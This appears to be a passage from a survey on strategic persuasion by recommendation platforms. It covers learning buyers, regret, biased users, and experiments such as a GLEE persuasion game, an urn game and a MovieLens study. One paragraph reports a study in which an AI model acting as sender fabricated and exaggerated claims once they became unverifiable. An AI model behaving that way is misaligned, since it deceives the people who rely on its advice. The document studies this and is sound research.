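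### Users who learn from experience

In each of these models, the user knows the platform's policy and computes a posterior from it. Suppose instead that the buyer knows neither the policy nor the share of good units. She records how units turned out after each message and uses a learning rule to decide when to buy. The seller knows the share of good units but is not bound to any policy. This is cheap talk, and the seller would sell nothing in a single round with a rational buyer.

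The buyer's regret is how much more she would have earned from the best fixed response to each message, such as "always buy when told to". For swap regret, the comparison also includes responses that depend on what she did at the time, such as "refuse whenever I bought, and leave my other choices alone". A *no-regret* rule makes average regret per round go to zero whatever the seller does, and a *no-swap-regret* rule does the same for swap regret. No-swap-regret is the stricter requirement because its comparison includes every fixed response as well.

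A no-regret buyer gives the seller almost the full commitment payoff. Suppose that her average regret is at most δ and that the seller always recommends a share x of the bad units, with x below 1/2. If she follows every "buy" message, she earns (1 − 2x)/3 per round more than if she ignores them all. If she ignores a fraction f of them, her regret is at least f × (1 − 2x)/3. This cannot exceed δ, so

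f ≤ 3δ/(1 − 2x).

Setting x further below 1/2 makes the buyer ignore fewer messages, but the seller then recommends fewer bad units. The best compromise is 1 − 2x = √(6δ), which guarantees the seller at least 2/3 − √(8δ/3) + δ sales per round.

| Buyer's average regret | Share of bad units recommended | Guaranteed sales per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

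In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) prove a similar result for users who usually choose an action that would have done nearly best on average in earlier rounds with the same message. The sender can get as close as it likes to the commitment payoff in the long run by keeping to one fixed policy, and it needs only a rough idea of how fast the user learns. The result requires every action to be the user's unique best choice in some state.

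The seller does better here than with rational buyers who see perfect reviews. Those buyers limit a purely strategic seller to 1/3. A learning buyer considers only past outcomes, not the seller's incentive to lie. She is willing to buy if half of the recommended units have been good, even though nothing stops the seller from lying about the next one.

A no-regret buyer cannot lose much either. Never buying is one of the fixed responses her regret is measured against, so she must have bought almost as many good units as bad ones. At most a third of all units are good, so sales cannot exceed 2/3 + δ per round. With more than two actions, though, a no-regret rule may not protect the user.

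### Changing what a message means

Chen and Lin give an example of a sender that gets more than its commitment payoff from a learning user. In a traffic version of the example, one of two roads is fast each day, with equal chance. A driver gains 1 if she takes the fast road, and the app gains 1 if she takes the slow one. If the driver knew the app's policy, the most the app could get on average would be 1/2, by giving no information.

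The driver follows past averages exactly. When she sees a message, she takes the road that has been fast more often after that message, and tosses a coin if the two roads are tied. The app shows a blue message until road A is fast, and on that day it shows a red one. It then shows blue until road B is fast, shows red on that day, and keeps alternating between the roads in this way.

After the red message, the fast road therefore alternates between A and B. On the first red day the record is tied, so the driver guesses and is wrong half the time. A was fast that day, so she takes A on the next red day and is wrong, because B is fast. The record is then tied again. She is wrong on three quarters of red days and on about half of blue days. Half of all days are red, so the app earns 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8 per day.

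The driver would have been right half of the time if she had taken road A every day, but her rule was right only 3/8 of the time, so it is not a no-regret rule. Adding the right amount of randomness to her choices would make it one. The app could then earn no more than about 1/2, because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

When interests are only partly opposed, a user can have no regret and still give the sender more than its commitment payoff. The buyer in the earlier example orders two units once her belief that a product is good reaches 1/3, and three once it reaches 2/3. Her payoff from two units could be 2 if the product is good and −1 if it is bad, and her payoff from three could be 3 or −3. One product in four is good, and a committed seller can sell at most 1.5 units a day on average.

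Suppose the buyer follows past averages. For the first 400 of 1,000 days, the seller recommends every good product and one bad product for every two good ones. After that, it recommends everything.

| Days | Good products recommended | Bad products recommended | Her usual order | Units sold | Her total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 400 | 100 | 50 | 3 | 450 | 150 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 150 | 450 | 2 | 1,200 | −150 |

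The seller sells 1,650 units, or 1.65 a day. By day 400, two thirds of the products recommended so far have been good. After that, only a quarter of newly recommended products are good, but the overall share falls gradually and doesn't reach 1/3 until day 1,000. Until then, the buyer keeps ordering two units.

Her total payoff is zero, and no fixed response to "buy" would have earned her more, so she has no regret. Ordering two units every time would also have earned her zero, and ordering three would have lost her 750. But she would have gained 150 by ordering nothing on the days she ordered two, so her swap regret is 0.15 a day. A no-swap-regret buyer would in effect track her two-unit orders separately, notice that they were losing money and stop placing them.

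If a user has no swap regret, the platform can't profit for long from changing its policy, even if it knows exactly how she learns. Treat each combination of a message and her response as a single message. In the rounds where a given combination occurs, her response must be nearly the best possible, or she would have swap regret. Taken together, the rounds look like one fixed policy that she almost obeys. No such policy can beat the commitment payoff by more than an amount proportional to her average swap regret, as long as each of her actions is clearly best at some belief.

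The seller therefore gains by changing its policy. Under a fixed policy, the averages settle at the true posteriors, and a user who follows them eventually makes the right choice. Chen and Lin confirm that a sender restricted to one policy cannot do much better than its commitment payoff. Many standard learning algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, approximately follow past averages, so software that shops for a user could have the same weakness.

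A user can also protect herself by asking for probabilities and checking them. Suppose the seller must state the chance that each product is good, and she acts on that number as long as the seller's forecasts are *calibrated*, so that, for example, about a third of the products given a one-third chance turn out to be good. A seller that passes this test over the whole period has produced a Bayes-plausible set of beliefs, so it sells at most 1.5 units a day. It can still reach 1.5 without commitment by stating a one-third chance for three quarters of the products, including all the good ones.

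The platform and the user may be learning at the same time. Zu and colleagues describe a model by Camara and colleagues (2020) in which neither side starts with a prior and the states need not follow any stable pattern. The user keeps a form of swap regret low, and the platform tries to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. The platform's regret depends on how much it loses by choosing policies that are robust to its mistakes, as it does when the share of good units is unknown.

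### Users who misunderstand the platform

Small mistakes by users do little harm to either side. If a buyer's belief may be off by up to five percentage points in either direction, the seller can recommend at most 41 percent of the bad units if it wants to be sure that she will buy, and sales fall from 0.67 to 0.61. If she always erred towards buying and the seller knew it, sales could rise to 0.74. Chen and Lin prove that such gains and losses are at most proportional to the user's mistake, again provided that each action is uniquely best in some state. To protect itself, the sender follows its usual policy most of the time and recommends whatever is best for the user the rest of the time.

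Without that condition, a tiny mistake can leave the sender with nothing. In one of their examples, two states are equally likely, and the sender gains only if the user takes a certain action in the first. The user is indifferent between her actions in the first state but prefers a different action in the second. If she is certain of the state and breaks ties in the sender's favour, the sender earns 1/2. If she has any doubt about the state, the different action is always at least as good for her, and the sender may earn nothing.

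A user can make larger mistakes about what kind of evidence a message provides. Suppose a platform checks a product once and shows the user the same recommendation several times before she decides whether to buy. She knows what share of bad products it recommends, but thinks each showing reports a new, independent check. The product is good with probability 1/3, and her payoffs are the same as in the single encounter.

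| Times she sees the recommendation | Bad products the platform can recommend | Chance of a sale | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.86 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.96 | −0.29 |

A user who understood the process would ignore the repeats. Because this user does not, her beliefs do not average back to her prior. Bayes plausibility therefore no longer limits the platform, and she would be better off without any messages. If the platform actually ran a new check each time, as the food supplement seller does on day two, repeating the message would reduce its sales.

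A suspicious user makes the opposite mistake and treats informative messages as noise. Suppose a seller recommends every good unit and a quarter of the bad ones, so that two thirds of the recommended units are good. The buyer thinks the seller may instead be recommending half of all units at random. Both policies produce the same number of "buy" messages, so she can learn which one the seller is using only from the quality of the units. If she gives probability w to the random policy, she expects a recommended unit to be good with probability 2/3 − w/3, and she buys as long as w is at most 1/2.

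Each good unit the buyer buys doubles her odds that the messages are informative, and each bad one halves them. If w, her probability that they are uninformative, starts at 1/2 and the first unit is bad, w rises to 2/3 and she stops buying. If she can learn a unit's quality only by buying it, she gets no further evidence and never starts again. Even though the seller's recommendations are worth following, the chance that she eventually stops is 1/2 if w starts at 1/2, and 1/8 if it starts at 1/5.

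A far-sighted buyer might keep buying for a while to learn whether the advice is good. The seller can also solve the problem by showing her how recommended units turned out for other people. A buyer who starts at w = 4/5 would then be willing to buy after seeing the outcomes of six recommended units on average, and she could recover from any later run of bad luck without buying.

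## What experiments and platform data show

Most of the models above assume that buyers follow a recommendation whenever doing so benefits them on average, and ignore it otherwise. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report testing this assumption in several thousand repeated games, which they ran in August 2026. The games were part of GLEE, a competition in which programs bargain, negotiate and persuade against a shared pool of other programs and people.

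In GLEE's persuasion game, one seller and one buyer play for 20 rounds. In each round, the seller offers a new unit at a fixed price. The unit is either good or worthless. The seller sees its quality and sends a message, and the buyer decides whether to buy. She then learns the quality, according to the players' instructions in *GLEE* (2024). The seller isn't bound to a policy, so this is cheap talk with perfect monitoring, as in one version of Best and Quigley's model, except that the same buyer stays for every round.

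### How much exaggeration a buyer should accept

Let p be the share of good units, v the value of a good unit to the buyer and c the price. She gains v − c on a good unit and loses c on a bad one. If the seller recommends every good unit and a share q of the bad ones, obeying is worthwhile as long as

p × (v − c) ≥ (1 − p) × q × c, that is, q ≤ s, where s = p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1).

In the example in GLEE's instructions, a third of the units are good, the price is $100 and a good unit is worth $120. The seller can recommend at most 10 percent of the bad units. In other games, the seller can recommend more of them. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2024) lists values of a good unit from 1.2 to 4 times the price.

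| Value of a good unit, in multiples of the price | s, if a third of units are good | Bad units the seller can recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.00 | all |
| 4 | 1.50 | all |

The third row shows the seller from the single encounter. In the last two rows, the buyer would buy even if she knew nothing about the unit, so an honest seller only loses sales by telling her which units are bad. Recommending every unit gives her no information, and the greedy policy also gives none when a buyer is already willing to buy.

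### What the buyers did

Four of Galat and Rizoiu's programs played the seller. In each game, a fixed rule randomly assigned the program to recommend 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the bad units. The researchers registered their tests before seeing any results and stopped at a preset time, when 7,391 games had been assigned. The main analysis uses the 6,425 games with standard wording.

Where s was at least 1, sellers who recommended every unit sold 0.807 of the maximum, compared with 0.613 for honest sellers. The difference of 0.194 (95 percent confidence interval 0.147 to 0.241) is based on 341 games with full recommendation and 337 with honest sellers. If buyers had followed the formula, they would have bought every unit, and full recommendation would have raised sales by the share of bad units, about 0.37 in these games. The actual increase was 52 percent of that.

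The shortfall could occur even if buyers reasoned well. The formula describes a buyer who cares only about the current unit, but these buyers faced the same seller for 20 rounds. Suppose a third of units are good and a good one is worth four times the price. Buying everything then gives the buyer an average surplus of a third of the price per round, while following honest advice would give her an average surplus equal to the price. She may therefore refuse some units to try to make the seller more honest, although this threat becomes less effective as the last round approaches.

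Where s was below 1, recommending everything lowered sales by 0.067. A buyer who knew the seller's policy would have bought nothing, but these buyers had to discover it. Across all the games, buyers facing a seller that recommended everything bought 78 percent of units in the first round and 46 percent by the sixth, the same as for honest sellers. These figures do not describe the games with high s alone, where average sales stayed at 0.807. From early to late rounds, purchases from sellers that recommended everything fell by 0.123 more than purchases from honest sellers, which is roughly how buyers who learn from experience would behave.

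The result for low s also fits Best and Quigley's finding that a seller with a perfect public record gains nothing by exaggerating. But it isn't a clean test of mild exaggeration, because in the $120 game even the lowest nonzero rate, 25 percent, is well over the 10 percent limit.

Some games also varied the wording at random. Replacing the standard text with a bare "Yes" or "No" changed sales by −0.001, and adding rhetoric changed them by −0.044. Both confidence intervals include zero, so there is no evidence here that eloquence helped the seller. This supports reducing messages to recommendations, as the theory does, though Galat and Rizoiu treat the comparison as exploratory.

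After the trial, the researchers changed their competition entry to recommend everything where s was at least 1. This gained nothing in those games (−0.016) over the entry's earlier schedule, which moved to full recommendation only late in the game. Three later measurements were negative where s was between 1 and 2, while sales rose where s was above 2. A buyer with s just above 1 gains very little by following the recommendation, so small doubts are enough to stop her from following it. These post-trial comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main trial, and the final adjustment to the entry was not randomised.

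### What the pool of opponents hides

Galat and Rizoiu do not report results for people and programs separately. The rise of 0.194 could mostly reflect how other entrants programmed their buyers, and it is weak evidence of how shoppers would respond.

The scoring might also lead buyers to take risks for a high rank that they would avoid if their goal were a good product. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) explains that the competition converts each payoff into a percentile among players with the same role and settings, adjusted for the strength of the opponent.

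The same opponent could also meet several of the four sellers. If a dishonest game made the opponent suspicious in the next game, an honest seller's results there would be worse too. The statistics don't account for this or for changes in the pool of opponents, which could happen quickly. In the bargaining games, the same named opponents accepted 45 percent of near-equal offers at one point, but only 33 percent when measured 18 hours later.

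No seller was bound to its policy, so the trial also cannot show the value of a binding promise. A laboratory experiment provides better evidence on that.

### Binding policies in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) used an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she correctly guesses the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. If red balls stand for good units, the odds and incentives match those of the single encounter, so a sender bound to a reporting rule should call a blue ball red half the time.

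The sender used sliders to set the probability of each message, and the receiver saw the settings. In some treatments, the sender could then look at the ball and secretly change the policy. The message came from the announced policy with a probability of 20 or 80 percent, and otherwise from the revised one. Each of the 384 New York University students played 25 paid rounds, with full feedback and a new partner every round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

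To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses a perfect Bayesian would make from the messages. The correlation is 1 if senders tell the truth, 0 if their messages are unrelated to the colour, and 1/2 if they follow the policy that is best for a sender who must commit to one. Half of the treatments allowed any message. The other half banned false statements but allowed a blank message.

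| Chance that the announced policy applies | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed | No false messages: predicted | No false messages: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed behaviour in the predicted direction under both rules. It made messages more informative when senders could lie, and let senders hide more when they could not. Senders were also clearly tempted to break their promises. In the 80 percent treatment with free messages, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced policies but only 0.02 for the secret revisions.

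Receivers trusted the same announced policy less when the sender was free to abandon it. When the policy implied that the ball was probably red, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if it was fully binding than if it applied only 20 percent of the time. They knew the sender's interest in both cases.

Senders used their commitment less well than the theory predicts. In the 80 percent treatment with free messages, 46 percent of strategies were close to the prediction, but another 30 percent amounted to reporting "red" regardless of the ball's color, in both the announced policy and the revision. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness* because these senders act as if they could not commit. They cannot tell whether the senders misunderstood the rules or had wrong beliefs about receivers. Commercial platforms can test their policies on millions of users, so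 they may be less prone to this mistake than students with 25 rounds of practice.

The receivers did not switch from blue to red exactly at a belief of 1/2 either. Given how they responded, the best policy for a sender fully bound to its policy would have had a correlation of about 0.60, which means calling roughly 37 percent of blue balls "red" instead of half. Lying less than the theory allows was therefore profitable, even though nobody was protecting a reputation.

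*Verification Required* (February 2026) compared similar rules with AI models as both sender and receiver. The sender fabricated and exaggerated much more when its claims became costless and unverifiable. The receiver's judgement was best when claims were verifiable and worst when they were not, partly because the receiver became too pessimistic. This comparison used only one pair of models, so its results may not apply to others.

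### Advisers who meet the same people again

Partners in the urn game changed every round, which separates the effect of commitment from that of reputation. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied reputation by keeping one adviser with the same five investors for 20 rounds.

In each round, an investor can keep 7 points or invest them for a return equal to the number of investors plus the quality of the project, a whole number from 0 to 5. If all five invest, each gets 5 plus the quality, so they gain only if the quality is at least 3. The adviser has a noisy estimate of the quality and recommends investing or not. It earns 10 points if everyone invests in a project of quality 1 or more, and only 2 if some hold back. It therefore has a reason to recommend investing at quality 1 or 2, even though the investors cannot gain.

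In a single round, the adviser could recommend every project with an estimated quality above zero, and the investors would do best to follow. In the experiment, advisers were more careful. They usually didn't recommend projects that were certain to harm investors, and sometimes kept quiet about projects that could have paid off but needed nearly everyone to invest. Bad advice made an adviser's later advice less effective, even with new groups who could see the adviser's history.

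Cooper and colleagues also replaced some advisers with a program that always followed the best one-shot policy. Investors earned less with the program, but the program earned no more than human advisers. Lost credibility cancelled the extra profit from bad recommendations, as in Best and Quigley's model.

However, investors still responded strongly to the adviser's recommendations when the researchers gave them the adviser's estimate of quality, because each investor needed to know what the others would do. A user choosing a film by herself doesn't have this reason to follow a recommendation.

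Repetition does not always produce honest advice. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, found that pairs in an ongoing relationship ended up close to babbling, where messages carry no information, even though honest communication was an equilibrium. The pairs failed to agree on how to divide the gains from sharing information. A theorist can select the best equilibrium for the sender, but the pairs had to find it themselves and usually did not. Cooper and colleagues' advisers may have had an easier task because their interests matched the investors' at most levels of quality.

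A University of Minnesota thesis, *Undestanding dishonest behavior*, found that senders lied much less to a fixed partner than to a series of strangers. The gap narrowed when receivers could send feedback to the sender. Feedback may therefore partly substitute for an ongoing relationship, which would matter on a marketplace where most buyers and sellers meet only once.

The most recent of these experiments shows that users' reliance on advice depends heavily on whether they learn if past advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), people talked to AI assistants that differed in how helpful their advice was. When participants received feedback after each conversation, they came to rely on some assistants more than others over the opening rounds. In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 144 psychology students and gave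 them no feedback, and the students' reliance on each assistant did not change systematically. Their stated opinions of the assistants still varied somewhat with quality, but whether they took the advice did not. A platform's record may therefore put little pressure on it to give good advice if its users rarely discover what they missed.

### How recommendations change beliefs about films

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a recommendation gives a user information about a product or only reminds her that it exists. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these two effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. Their main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

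For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three groups of 250. The site could recommend films from only the first group. In a survey, it also showed users the titles and posters of films from the first and second groups and asked what rating they expected to give each film and how sure they were. The survey reminded users of a film without recommending it. The third group served as a control.

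| Group | Share watched, strict measure | Share watched, based on ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Survey and recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

(The figures cover matched sets of three films in which at least one film appeared in a survey or a recommendation.)

Recommendations clearly did more than remind people under both measures. The effect of the reminder alone is less certain. It added 0.2 percentage points under the strict measure and 1.1 under the looser one, which counts every new rating as a viewing and so may include films that users had seen long before.

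The surveys also measured users' beliefs directly, which persuasion models treat as the only route from message to action. On average, users' expected ratings matched the ratings they gave after watching. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. Each extra star of expected quality, on a five-star scale, was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of watching.

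But recommendations changed users' measured beliefs very little. On average, they had no clear effect on how sure users were or on how close their expectations were to the site's predictions. An effect was visible only among users who had been unsure. For the least certain, the estimates imply that a recommendation brought the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the site's prediction. Even if all of that movement was upwards, it would be associated with a rise of only about 0.06 percentage points in the chance of watching. The recommendations raised viewing by at least 20 times that amount.

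The surveys would miss much of the change because they measured beliefs again only for films the user still hadn't watched, so anyone whom the recommendation had persuaded at once dropped out. A recommendation also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2 percent in the control group, while the survey alone had no effect. Users who opened the page changed their beliefs more. Part of the recommendation's effect was to make users look for more information, whereas in the usual model the message itself carries all the information.

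In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a revised version of the study, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that information has a stronger influence than exposure. This supports modelling recommendations as persuasion, but the measured changes in belief were small, so the standard model may not describe how recommendations work.

### When the platform has something to sell

MovieLens earns nothing when a user watches a film, so its users have no reason to suspect its advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people discount recommendations when they know the platform profits from their choice. To measure that, researchers would have to show users the same recommendations while varying what those users know about the platform's profits.

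The closest evidence comes from other settings. The receivers in the urn game discounted announcements that the sender could revise, and investors responded more strongly to "buy" ratings after brokers had to publish how often they gave them. Both groups could see something about the sender's policy, whereas the students with AI assistants could not see how past advice had turned out and didn't adjust their behaviour. If shoppers resemble the students, a general suspicion that a platform is biased may do little to protect them unless they can also see how its past recommendations turned out.

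Even accurate ratings help consumers only in some markets. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large preregistered online experiment on rating systems. When people agreed on which products were better, ratings helped more of them choose the right one. When tastes differed, ratings did not improve their welfare, but filtered ratings and personalised recommendations did. This fits the theory of exploration with hidden tastes.

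### Mechanisms that still rest on theory

These studies directly test the limit on exaggeration, the value of commitment, the effect of a record on advice and the influence of recommendations on beliefs. They leave most of the dynamic mechanisms untested.

GLEE, the urn game and the investment game all draw a new state each round, so none can show whether a sender should stay silent while a belief drifts, or whether the greedy policy works when quality persists. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), which collects users' beliefs about films before they choose, could help with the related question of how quickly the effect of a recommendation fades.

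The only real-world parallel to Best and Quigley's coarse ratings is the brokerage rule, and the evidence on that rule is inconclusive. Bohren and colleagues varied the rating system to see what helped consumers, not what a strategic seller could gain by it.

No sender in these experiments could commit to rewarding a user's obedience today with better information tomorrow. None earned money from the time a user spent waiting for an answer, so the predictions about holding attention are also untested here. The MovieLens experiment randomised recommendations to measure their effect on each user, but it used films with high predicted ratings so that the advice stayed useful. A test of incentivised exploration would have to recommend options the platform knows little about, and check whether users still follow the recommendations once they understand that some of them are being asked to experiment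 for the benefit of others.
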